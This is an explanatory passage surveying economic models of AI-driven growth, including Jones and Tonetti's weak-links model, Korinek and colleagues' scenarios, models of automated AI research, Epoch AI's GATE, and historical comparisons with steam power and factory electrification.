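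Suppose the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, which makes the exponent −1. If two equally important tasks each produce 1 unit, total output Y is also 1. If the first task's output rises tenfold, Y rises to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. Y can't exceed 2, however much the first task's output grows.

Suppose a machine does the first task and improves by 5% a year, while the second task never changes. Total output initially grows by 2.5% a year. Growth falls to 1.4% after 20 years and to 0.4% after 50, because the machine's task has by then fallen from 50% to 8% of all spending. The economy can keep growing only if machines take over more tasks.

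Two opposing effects may explain how the US automated so much work without a lasting change in how income was divided. Automation raises capital's share of income, the part that goes to owners of machines and other assets, while the growing abundance of machine-made output lowers it. BBVA OpenMind contrasts this explanation with another, in which capital's share stays constant because new tasks for people keep appearing.

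### What unlimited AI would add

The model also gives a formula for what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks. Let s be the share of GDP that now pays for those tasks. In competitive markets, that is also their share of the sum inside the brackets above. With infinite productivity their terms disappear, and the sum falls to a fraction 1 − s of what it was. Raising it to the power σ/(σ−1) gives

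new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this formula to software, which is about 2% of US GDP, and to cognitive work. Workers receive about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for tasks that someone could do remotely on a computer, so s is one-third for cognitive work.

| σ | Gain from infinitely productive software | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive work |
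|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 3,744% |

(The paper gives 18% for cognitive work at σ = 0.3, but the formula gives 19%.) At σ = 1 no task is essential, and the gain is infinite even for software.

If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for 95% of costs, output at σ = 0.3 would be 3.6 times as high. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would produce about the same increase in 65 years.

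The formula keeps the output of all other tasks constant, which means that people whose work AI takes over produce nothing afterwards. Suppose that GDP is divided equally between cognitive workers, other workers and owners of capital, and that the cognitive workers instead move into the other workers' jobs and do them as well as the existing workers. The remaining human tasks then get twice as much labour. At σ = 0.3, output rises by 48% instead of 19%, and at σ = 0.5 it doubles. An accountant can't quickly become an electrician, so the smaller figures are more realistic for the first years and the larger ones for later.

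Weak links also make an economy fragile. At σ = 0.5, infinitely productive software would add 2% to output, but losing 90% of what software does would cut output by 15%. Jones thinks AI's harms may come before its large gains, because a bad actor who uses AI to hack the financial system needs to break only one link.

### Evidence on how essential tasks are

Computers are a useful precedent. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and most industries use computers. If other things could easily replace human tasks, cheap computing should have made up a growing share of the economy. Income from computers rose in the late 1990s from about 3.7% to 4.3% of the value that US private business produces, but it has since fallen to about 3.0%. Slides from the Hoover Institution (2025) show a similar decline in this income as a share of GDP.

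Using computers for new tasks raises this share, and cheaper computing lowers it if σ is below one. The decline since 2000 therefore suggests that the price of computing fell faster than its use spread to new tasks. The data come from a December 2024 release, so they miss most of the spending on AI data centres. If AI spreads to new tasks faster than it gets cheaper, the share should start rising again.

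More formal estimates of σ are indirect, because economists usually measure how easily capital replaces labour in a whole industry or economy. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey that puts this elasticity at 0.3, a recent paper that puts it at 0.4 to 0.5, and another that puts it at 0.5 to 0.7. These figures include firms' freedom to hand tasks over to machines, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower. Jones and Tonetti therefore use 0.3.

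Today's elasticity may also be a poor guide after a very large change. The writer Barnett argued in 2025 that remote work could easily replace other work, so a huge supply of AI remote workers could raise output enormously. A reply, *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, points out that a high elasticity in aggregate data doesn't rule out a bottleneck. In medicine, for example, patients replace many visits with video consultations when these get cheaper, so the two look like close substitutes. Once patients have replaced all the visits they can, the rest are for things like surgery, which even free video consultations can't replace. Low estimates have the same problem, since an invention may remove a bottleneck that looks permanent today.

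### How much past growth came from automation

No official statistics track the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector, such as installing windshields in car factories. Each task had to be one that people could do in principle and that existed both in 1950 and today. The tool then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in different years. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

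The next step was to separate improvements in people's work from the effects of automation. When machines take over some tasks, the same workforce can put more labour into each remaining task. At σ = 0.3, this effect adds 1.7%/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4% a year, to the productivity of labour in the model. Measured growth is only 2.3%, which leaves roughly −0.1% a year for everything else, including any improvement in how well people do a given task. Official statistics already separate out the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti suggest that a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays today than in 1950.

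With those numbers, growth in total factor productivity (TFP) breaks down as follows:

TFP growth = people and other sources + capital's share × machines' faster improvement

1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

This calculation assumes that firms tend to automate tasks with above-average labour costs. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines are often good at what people find hard, such as chess, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. If firms mostly automated tasks that needed little labour, people's improvement would account for more of past growth, and machines' improvement for less.

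In a thought experiment, Jones and Tonetti then stop new automation in 1950 but let the machines already in use improve as fast as they did in reality. At least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 disappears. As in the example with two tasks, a machine that keeps getting better at the same work adds less and less to growth, and most growth comes from giving machines more kinds of work.

### The feedback from automation to ideas

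In Jones's pessimistic scenario, inventions such as electrification and computers only kept US growth from slowing below its usual 2% a year, and AI may be the next such invention. The dynamic model in the joint paper allows for faster growth, because automation also speeds up the search for new ideas.

The stock of ideas, Q, grows according to

dQ/dt = qR^λQ^ϕ

where R is research spending, a fixed share of output, and q is a constant. The paper sets λ (lambda) to 1 and ϕ (phi) to −2. New ideas therefore get harder to find as the stock grows, and research spending must grow three times as fast as the stock to keep ideas growing at a constant rate. A 1% increase in ideas makes people 0.5% more productive at a task and machines 4.1% more productive. Firms then give machines more tasks, output rises, and more money goes into research. Research uses the same goods as everything else, so automating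 production also makes research cheaper.

Whether this feedback builds up or dies out depends on the index of increasing returns, Φ (capital phi):

Φ = λ/(1 − ϕ) × (θₗ + θₖ × capital's share / (1 − capital's share))

Here θₗ (theta) is the effect of ideas on people's productivity, which is 0.5, and θₖ is their effect on machines' productivity. Φ is the percentage by which output rises in response to an initial 1% rise, once the extra research has led to new ideas and those ideas have led to more automation.

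Jones and Tonetti calculate Φ for two cases. In the first, machines throughout the economy keep improving as they have in US private business since 1950, by 3.6% a year relative to people. Φ is then 0.95, so an initial 1% leads to another 0.95%, then 0.90%, and so on. These shrinking rounds add up to about 20%. In the second case, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, by 9.5% a year relative to people. Φ is then 2.06, so each round is about twice as large as the last, and growth explodes.

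When Φ is below one, the growth rate per person settles at

Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

With a population growing by 1% a year and Φ at 0.95, the formula gives growth of 19% a year. If Φ were 0.90, it would give 9%. The formula is too sensitive to Φ to forecast the distant future. The paper's parameters are also slightly inconsistent. Under its own formula, its printed values imply that capital's share settles at 41%, not 36%, which would raise Φ in the first case from 0.95 to about 1.1 and eventually make growth explode.

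This hardly matters for the next few decades. The paper's simplified equation estimates that an explosion would occur after 1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth) years. That is 500 years if Φ is 1.1 and initial growth is 2%, and about 23 years in the computer case, where Φ is 2.06 and initial growth is 4.2%. In the full simulation of that case, the explosion takes closer to 40 years because weak links slow the feedback.

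### Three endings with the same first decades

The simulations can end in three ways, depending on what happens to the last few tasks.

If machines eventually become cheaper than people at everything, output no longer depends on human labour, growth explodes, and capital's share of income rises to 100%. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026) summarises a talk in which Jones and Tonetti estimated that, in this case, income would become infinite in about two centuries, assuming past trends continue.

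If people always have to do a few per cent of tasks, growth speeds up for a long time but then slows to the rate at which people themselves improve, which the paper sets at 0.5% a year. Workers end up with all the income, because machine-made output is so plentiful that it costs almost nothing. Benjamin Jones, who worked on the 2018 model, argues in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) that bottlenecks and falling prices could make automation benefit workers.

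In the baseline, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Capital's share stays close to 36%, and growth keeps rising for a very long time.

In the version of 29 March 2026, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if past trends continue, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks.

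These numbers keep changing. In the January draft, the gain by 2060 was 19%. In slides Jones presented on 1 May, it was 15%, and growth in the computer case, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", was 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, also reports 13% and gives a value of 0.2 for σ. A lower σ alone should slow growth, so other parts of the model must also have changed. Jones's published essay seems to use 0.2 too. According to Conversable Economist, the essay says GDP rises by 19% if AI replaces cognitive labour that accounts for half of all inputs, which is what the formula gives when σ is 0.2.

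The dates in the computer case may also need adjusting, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the usual US rate. If machines across the economy only start improving that fast in 2030, for example, the explosion would come about ten years later.

The endings look alike for so long because they differ only in the last few per cent of tasks. In 2023, people still did 19% of tasks by the paper's measure. The table shows how long that share would take to fall to 3% and to 1% if machines took over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year.

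| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Years until people do 3% | Years until people do 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business since 1950) | 108 | 172 |
| 4.2% (computer industry, 1987–2017) | 43 | 69 |
| 10% | 18 | 28 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 4.2 |

In the simulation that continues past trends, automation gradually speeds up, so the paths separate after about 75 years instead of 108. Until then, output can't be used to predict which path the economy will follow.

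### How much depends on the assumptions

ChatGPT's estimate of past automation is probably the least reliable number in the paper. In January, Jones and Tonetti called it the key "weak link" in their results, and they plan to repeat the estimate many times to check its consistency. If the true rate of automation were half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Φ would then be roughly 0.6 to 0.8 by another of the paper's formulas, and long-run growth would be between 1% and 3.5% a year instead of 19%, leaving little of the acceleration.

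σ affects the long-run result more than the timing. By the same formula, Φ in the private business case is about 0.9 at σ = 0.2 and 1.3 at σ = 0.5. The published estimates are therefore compatible with either an eventual explosion or none. But even at Φ = 1.3, the explosion is more than 150 years away.

The model also uses a fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat new inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers have always had to till the soil, for example, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. This works less well for tasks that did not exist in 1950, such as repairing computers. If the economy keeps creating work that only people can do, the human share of tasks may never shrink towards zero. But companies sometimes get rid of a task without automating it. A restaurant no longer needs waiters, for instance, if customers collect their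 food at the counter. The model leaves out this possibility, so it may exaggerate how long a weak link can hold back output.

### The case for much faster growth

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He accepts most of the model but not its rate of automation. Past machines did one job, or a few related ones, and engineers had to design a new one for the next job. Current AI systems can transfer what they learn from one task to another, so they might remove many weak links at about the same time. The industry data in the paper end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this. He thinks robots will be able to do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030. After that, σ would no longer measure how much human labour holds back growth, because the remaining bottlenecks would mostly be things like energy.

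For the human share of tasks to fall from 19% to 1% in about four years, machines would have to take over half of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 1.7% a year in the past.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, questions the model's structure. In the model, new ideas improve all machines in a fixed pattern. Real companies would concentrate their research on the bottlenecks, because once everything else is nearly free, the tasks that still need people account for almost all costs. The model also has no separate feedback in which AI improves AI, and it leaves out digital workers, which companies could copy in large numbers while the human workforce grows by 1% a year.

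Coey also objects that a computer in the model can replace someone at a task but can't help them do it better, which matters even if some tasks always need a person. If AI instead made people 3% more productive every year at the tasks they keep, growth would eventually settle at 3% in the scenario where those tasks never disappear, six times the paper's figure. Coey doesn't build an alternative model, so he shows in which direction the paper's estimates could be off, but not by how much.

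Jones and Tonetti answer part of this criticism with the computer case, meant to represent a break with the past, in which decades still pass before growth explodes. In his May slides, Jones writes that growth could explode "but slowly", citing self-driving cars. More than 20 years have passed since driverless cars competed in a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, even though the potential market was huge. The example is a good reply to the argument that companies will direct their research at bottlenecks, since they did so for driving and it still took decades. It is a weaker reply to the argument about general-purpose AI, because for most of that time engineers were building systems that could only drive.

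The computer case isn't an upper limit either. It uses the history of an industry that makes computers and electronics, where machines took over about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year. That history doesn't show how fast AI that can learn many kinds of work will take over tasks in hospitals or on building sites. The paper's data contain hints that automation could be slower or faster. It has slowed slightly in private business as a whole since 2000, even though computers kept improving rapidly, but it has sped up substantially in software.

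Bayesian Investor's evidence is strongest for cognitive work, where AI has improved quickly on many benchmarks. He extends the trend in METR's time horizons, which come mainly from software tasks, to physical work, and cites two research projects on robot dexterity as support. His forecast depends on this extrapolation, which is a big step. If AI took over all cognitive work within ten years and physical work stayed as it is, the 19% gain at σ = 0.3 would add nearly 2 percentage points a year to growth over that decade. If the displaced workers were fully employed in the remaining tasks, the addition would be about 4 points. US growth would be two or three times its usual rate in these cases, but growth of 30% a year would require robots to take over most physical work as well.

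## Simulations of AI feedback and physical limits

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes paths for output, wages and employment under three sets of assumptions about AI, labelled modest, substantial and extreme. It attaches no probabilities to them. In at least one scenario, US growth exceeds 15% a year by 2030, whereas Charles Jones's model with Tonetti takes decades to reach very fast growth. The paper's publisher, the Anthropic Institute, is part of the company that makes Claude.

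### Three inputs multiplied together

In the model, AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP) is approximately

rise in TFP ≈ labour share × m × d × a

where m is the share of human tasks that AI can affect, d the share of that work people actually do with AI, and a the gain each time. The gain is in logarithms, so 0.30 means 35% more output for the same cost, and 0.80 means 2.2 times as much.

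| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected (m) | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Diffusion (d) | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain per task (a) | 0.30–0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| GDP compared with no AI (%) | | +1.6 | +8.3 | +32.4 |
| GDP growth (% a year) | | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Unemployment (%) | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Labour share (%) | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |

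The extreme scenario starts with a gain of 0.45, so the product of the three inputs rises from 0.0063 to 0.24, about 38-fold. Diffusion alone rises sixfold, which is about equal to the combined increase in the other two.

The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. In all three, m and d start at the same values and then follow S-curves. At the start of 2028, their product is 0.7% in the modest scenario, 1.5% in the substantial one and 4.5% in the extreme one. Two years later, it is 1.2%, 5.4% and 24%.

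Only the mid-2026 inputs are based on data, and even those required some judgement; the 2030 inputs are all assumptions. The figure for tasks affected comes from records of what people use Claude for at work. For diffusion, Korinek and colleagues started from a survey in which 18% of US firms used AI in late 2025, and chose a lower number because those firms use it for few of their tasks. The gains per task reflect field trials and results at leading firms, but are about a quarter of what another study estimated from conversations with Claude.

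GDP rises by more than TFP because AI makes investment more profitable. In the extreme scenario, TFP is 13% higher than without AI, but the capital stock is 56% higher. Total labour income is almost the same as without AI, so capital owners receive nearly all the gain.

The unemployment figures depend heavily on how quickly wages adjust. AI reduces demand for workers in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of US workers. In the main calculation, each year their pay closes half of the gap between its current level and the level that would keep them all employed. In the extreme scenario, if pay adjusted immediately, it would be 42% lower than without AI, and total unemployment would be 3.1%. If pay closed a tenth of the gap each year, it would end up slightly higher than without AI, but unemployment would reach 15.2%. Economists do not agree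 on how quickly wages adjust.

### Why other estimates are lower

The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate is a common low-end benchmark. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put it at less than 2% of US GDP over ten years, and Korinek and colleagues place it slightly below their modest scenario. Acemoglu relies on Hulten's theorem, which adds up the cost savings on all tasks, weighting each by its share of spending. The formula above applies the same theorem.

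In the modest scenario, AI does 4% of human tasks (0.2 × 0.2), so TFP rises by 0.6 × 0.04 × 0.30, or about 0.7%. Extra investment brings the gain in GDP to 1.6%. With the extreme inputs, the same multiplication gives 14%. A low estimate therefore comes from expecting AI to do few tasks or save little on each, and the method doesn't rule out large effects.

Growth is slower in Jones and Tonetti's model mainly because automation is slower. Their two cases start from historical rates, with 1.7% or about 4% of the remaining human tasks automated each year, whereas the inputs to Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario imply about 8%. Korinek and colleagues chose that path, so their model estimates its effects on the economy but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

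The two models also cover different periods. The scenarios end in 2030, largely because they leave out robots, while much of the acceleration in Jones and Tonetti's model comes after 2030.

The scenarios assume that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks is 0.5, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. The lower value would reduce the extreme scenario's TFP gain by 2030 only from about 13% to 12%. This is because weak links hold back output far more when AI makes some tasks almost free than when it roughly doubles productivity on them.

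### AI that speeds up AI research

Research contributes very little to the three scenarios. In the extreme scenario, research spending stays the same share of GDP, and GDP is 32% larger, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030. If research spending stayed that much higher, the stock would eventually be about 10% larger. Korinek and colleagues say these effects are probably a lower bound, because new ideas don't improve AI in their model. Any gains from AI improving itself are already included in the values they chose for a.

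Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model that feedback explicitly. Korinek is an author of this paper too. The simplest version of the feedback involves only software. Let S be the quality of AI software and R the amount of research:

growth rate of S = c × R^λ / S^β

The constant c sets the overall speed. λ (lambda) measures how much extra research helps, and β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. When people do the research and their number grows steadily, software quality eventually grows λ/β times as fast as research.

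If AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, software that is twice as good lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. R then grows in proportion to S, and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ/β is above one and slows down if it is below one.

For example, suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes 12 months. If β is 0.8, the second doubling takes 10.4 months and the third 9.1, and the equation produces infinitely many doublings in less than eight years. If β is 1.25, the second doubling takes 14.3 months and the third 17.

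Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that researchers usually estimate λ/β by checking whether algorithm quality has grown faster than the research that went into it. But a sudden increase in the number of AI researchers may help less than the same increase spread over decades. A team that has to see the result of one experiment before designing the next can't save much time by adding a thousand members.

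Davidson and colleagues add other research sectors and a second kind of feedback, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes when the combined feedback outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Suppose a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.8% through AI research, which is too little for the feedback to sustain itself. If better chips and higher research spending add another 0.3%, the total passes 1% and growth explodes, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's model when Φ is above one.

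Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, output becomes infinite within six years, so growth would be extremely fast well before then. Essential human tasks don't prevent this result if automation spreads quickly enough. They calibrated the simulation to trends in AI progress, but they assume that software research is fully automated.

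Nobody seems to have measured the whole condition yet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves for future work both estimating it with economic feedback included and measuring the return to research when research inputs are not growing steadily. For now, researchers rely on judgement. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives software feedback about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, better chip technology about 65%, and higher chip production about 80%. Higher chip production may be the most likely to work, but it also requires the most construction.

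### Investment that builds more AI

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates a world economy in which investors buy chips and fund AI research. In the model, AI with more computing power can do more tasks, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, says the main mechanism is turning labour into something an economy can accumulate, since companies can add digital workers as fast as they can build and run the hardware.

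The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), ties automation to effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Automation begins when the training compute of the largest AI model passes one threshold and is complete when it reaches a second, higher one. Between the two, each tenfold increase automates the same share of the tasks that were not yet automated at the start. That share is a quarter if the second threshold is 10,000 times the first, and half if it is 100 times the first.

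Growth therefore accelerates as long as compute rises through this range fast enough for new automation to outweigh the drag from tasks that people still do. Models of this type usually predict that growth levels off at a high rate after full automation. GATE leaves out AI's effect on research outside AI, and that effect could keep growth accelerating.

With GATE's default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, according to Potlogea and Ho. Growth above 30% requires AI to be able to do about 50–70% of tasks. Growth can be this fast despite weak links because GATE's are fairly mild, with a σ of about 0.6. If AI did 30% of tasks at no cost and the workers who had done them moved smoothly into the rest, labour's total contribution could rise to about 2.5 times its original level. If those workers stopped working, it could still rise to 1.7 times. An economy moving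 quickly towards either level could grow by 20% a year for a while, but it would need further automation to sustain that rate.

GATE's timing is much less credible than this mechanism. In the default run, the economy grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The run also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 50 times the $500 billion commitment for OpenAI's Stargate project. One reason these figures are so high is that a single planner makes all the decisions in the model and knows in advance when automation will pay off. Real companies don't know this, and they capture only part of the benefit of their research.

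Potlogea and Ho therefore tested a version with uncertain investors, research benefits that companies partly ignore, and displaced workers who never find other work. Growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. The first two changes lower initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far above actual spending. They take this gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but acknowledge that investors may see problems the model misses. Investment is one of the few GATE results that we can already compare with reality, and it is off by a very large factor. The growth rates depend on that investment, so they deserve similar caution.

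### Data from automated work

Even with plenty of computing power, AI may lack examples of how to do a job. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, study a loop in which doing a task produces data that make machines better at it. A machine's productivity is proportional to D^η, where D is the accumulated data and η (eta) is between zero and one. If η is 0.5, four times as much data makes the machine twice as productive.

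If tasks share no data, machines eventually take over all of them when σ is at most 1/η. Since 1/η is always above one, this includes every case in which all tasks are essential. As machines get better at tasks with plenty of data, their output becomes cheap, and capital moves to the tasks that still limit production. Machines then collect data there too. If σ is above 1/η, customers can buy more of the products that machines already make well, so capital may stay where the data are, and people may keep some tasks permanently.

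Data from one task can also be useful for others. An AI system that has learned to handle insurance claims might need fewer examples to learn to handle warranty claims. If such links connect all tasks, directly or through a chain, automation is complete in the long run for any values of σ and η.

The long run may be very long, though. If the capital stock is fixed and tasks share no data, the human share of tasks falls as a power of time. For example, it could be 40% after 10 years, 20% after 20, 10% after 40 and 5% after 80. In simulations, sharing data between tasks boosts automation but doesn't make it much faster in the long run.

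Sharing data within one industry can even delay automation elsewhere. Suppose data from software tasks mostly help with other software tasks. As AI gets better at software, chips become more valuable there, so they take longer to become profitable to use in other industries. Rapid automation of programming would then be a poor guide to how soon AI spreads to the rest of the economy.

Growth becomes explosive in this model once the economy can also build more machines. If each unit of capital produces A units of output a year, people reinvest a share s of output, and a fraction δ (delta) of capital wears out, growth in a fully automated economy is about

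growth = sA − δ

More machines produce more data, which raises A. If A keeps rising with output, even slowly, growth keeps accelerating, and output becomes infinite in finite time.

Farboodi and colleagues prove this for an economy with similar tasks, but they don't estimate when it would happen. They base their productivity formula on studies of how AI errors fall with more data, and they call the step from errors to economic productivity a substantial assumption. They also assume that all producers share data for free and that the data never go out of date. A real insurer would be unlikely to give its claims files to competitors, so the loop would probably be slower in practice.

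### Chips, power, construction and robots

All three feedback loops need physical equipment at some point. If the trends in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* continue, the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much computing power as those of 2025 and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI considers shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons growth might be slower.

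In GATE, building computing capacity faster costs more, but the model doesn't fully cover electricity supply or the capacity of chip factories. There are also limits to spreading a calculation over more chips. The technical paper cites an estimate that delays in moving data between chips could severely restrict training runs somewhere beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations.

Korinek and colleagues estimate roughly how such shortages would affect the whole economy. They assume the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% increase in what its owners earn from renting it out, partly because investors worldwide can finance computing equipment and companies can build it in a year or two. Under this assumption, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 32% higher than without AI, and the average wage 10% higher. If the stock grew by only 1% for every 1% increase, GDP would be 21% higher, and the average wage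 would be 9% lower because the owners of scarce equipment could charge more for it. With unlimited capital at today's return, GDP would be 43% higher and the average wage 30% higher.

Robots matter even more for explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically in a wide range of models. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough on its own to produce explosive growth. GATE assumes that AI can replace people at every task without extra equipment, though Epoch AI acknowledges that in practice AI would often need robots.

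No economy has yet run on factories and robots that reproduce themselves, so we can only calculate how fast they could double, not measure it. The growth formula above gives a rough estimate if we add the time it takes to build a factory. The table assumes that people reinvest half of all output and that 5% of capital wears out each year.

| Yearly output from $1 of capital | Years to double if construction is instant | Years to double if it takes 1 year | Years to double if it takes 2 years |
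|---|---|---|---|
| $0.29 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| $1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| $3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The first row uses the ratio of capital to output in Korinek and colleagues' model before AI. At that ratio, replacing every worker would not produce explosive growth, even if people reinvested half of all output. Growth of 30% a year means doubling in about 2.6 years, so machines would have to produce roughly their own value every year. The ratio could also fall at first, because today's output includes workers' contribution, and people would have to buy robots to replace them.

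Construction time makes little difference in the first row but almost triples the doubling time in the last. Better AI might therefore speed up growth less and less unless it also shortened construction. It could do this by improving designs and schedules or running more robots on building sites, but concrete would still need time to set.

Physical experiments slow down research in a similar way. AI can propose a thousand new battery materials in an afternoon, but a lab has to make them and charge them hundreds of times. The GATE paper points out that data from physical experiments can be especially expensive. Software research depends on such experiments much less than chip technology or medicine does, so it could accelerate years earlier.

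People also do much of the work behind AI, from building data centres to running power plants. The forum post *Explosive growth from substitution* argues that AI can free growth from the limits of the human workforce only if it becomes a large majority of the economy and its whole supply chain needs little labour. If $30 of every $100 spent on AI services still paid for human work in that chain, a tenfold expansion at the same prices and wages would require ten times as many of those workers. The author knows of no serious attempt to measure this share, although researchers could estimate it from current data without predicting what AI will be able to do.

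## What steam, electricity, computers and tractors show

In growth models, the transition can take five years or a century, depending on numbers that nobody has measured for AI. Economic historians have measured some of these numbers for earlier technologies. Steam, electricity and computers all spread for decades before they raised productivity much, and tractors took about forty years to replace most farm horses. But the reasons for the delay differed, and not all of them apply to AI.

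### Steam power in Britain

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Sixty years later, Britain still got as much power from water as from steam, and steam engines made up about 1.5% of its capital. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how many percentage points steam added each year to the growth of British output per worker:

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
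|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

For stationary engines, part of each figure comes from the falling cost of steam power. The rest is the growth of horsepower per worker multiplied by the engines' share of national income. Horsepower per worker grew 3.9% a year in both 1800–1830 and 1870–1910, but the engines' share of national income was 0.4% in the first period and 2.2% in the second, so this growth added 0.016 percentage points a year in the first and 0.086 in the second. Even rapid growth in the use of a technology adds almost nothing to the total while the technology is a tiny part of the economy.

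Steam power spread slowly mainly because it was expensive. A steam horsepower cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. By 1870 it cost £8, largely because of high-pressure engines, which became economical in textile mills only after a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s. Work that took 12.5 pounds of coal with Watt's engine took 5 pounds with a high-pressure engine. Mill owners who kept their waterwheels in 1820 were often making the right choice, so steam is a poor precedent for delays in adopting a technology that already works well.

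*Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), the published version of the study, puts steam's greatest impact about a hundred years after Watt's invention. The 2003 version puts it about 80 years after. The two figures are compatible, since the peak period ran from 81 to 101 years after the patent.

Even at its peak, steam contributed only about a third of the growth in British output per worker, which was roughly 1.15% a year between 1831 and 1873 according to the growth accounts that Crafts uses. The estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as factories moving closer together once they no longer needed a river. Crafts thinks these benefits were negligible before 1850 and perhaps much larger afterwards, which would make the late peak more pronounced.

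### Electric motors in US factories

US factories probably first used electric motors in 1883. The figures below compare the spread of motors with output per hour in manufacturing. They are calculated from data in Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

| Year | Motors' share of the power driving machinery (%) | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Growth over the previous decade (% a year) |
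|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3 | 127 | 2.4 |
| 1899 | 4.8 | 146 | 1.4 |
| 1909 | 24.7 | 167 | 1.3 |
| 1919 | 53.1 | 187 | 1.1 |
| 1929 | 78.4 | 322 | 5.6 |

The use of electric motors spread slightly more between 1909 and 1919 than between 1919 and 1929, but productivity grew about five times as fast in the second decade. The number of motors can't explain the faster growth, so Devine (1983) looks in *From Shafts to Wires* at how factories used them.

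In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long steel shafts that hung from the ceilings. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows beside them. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a main shaft broke, a whole room or the whole factory stopped.

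The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Starting in the 1890s, other factories divided their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. Finally, manufacturers put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts.

Energy savings were a small part of the benefit. Dividing machines into groups typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel was about 0.5–3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of the total. With a motor on each machine, a manufacturer could arrange the machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead where the belts had been, and move one machine without stopping the others. At an engineering meeting in 1901, Professor F. B. Crocker summarised reports that output often rose by 20–30% with the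 same machines, floor space and number of workers. Most of these reports came from enthusiasts, but one locomotive maker valued the benefits enough to say he would have switched even if the motors had used several times as much power.

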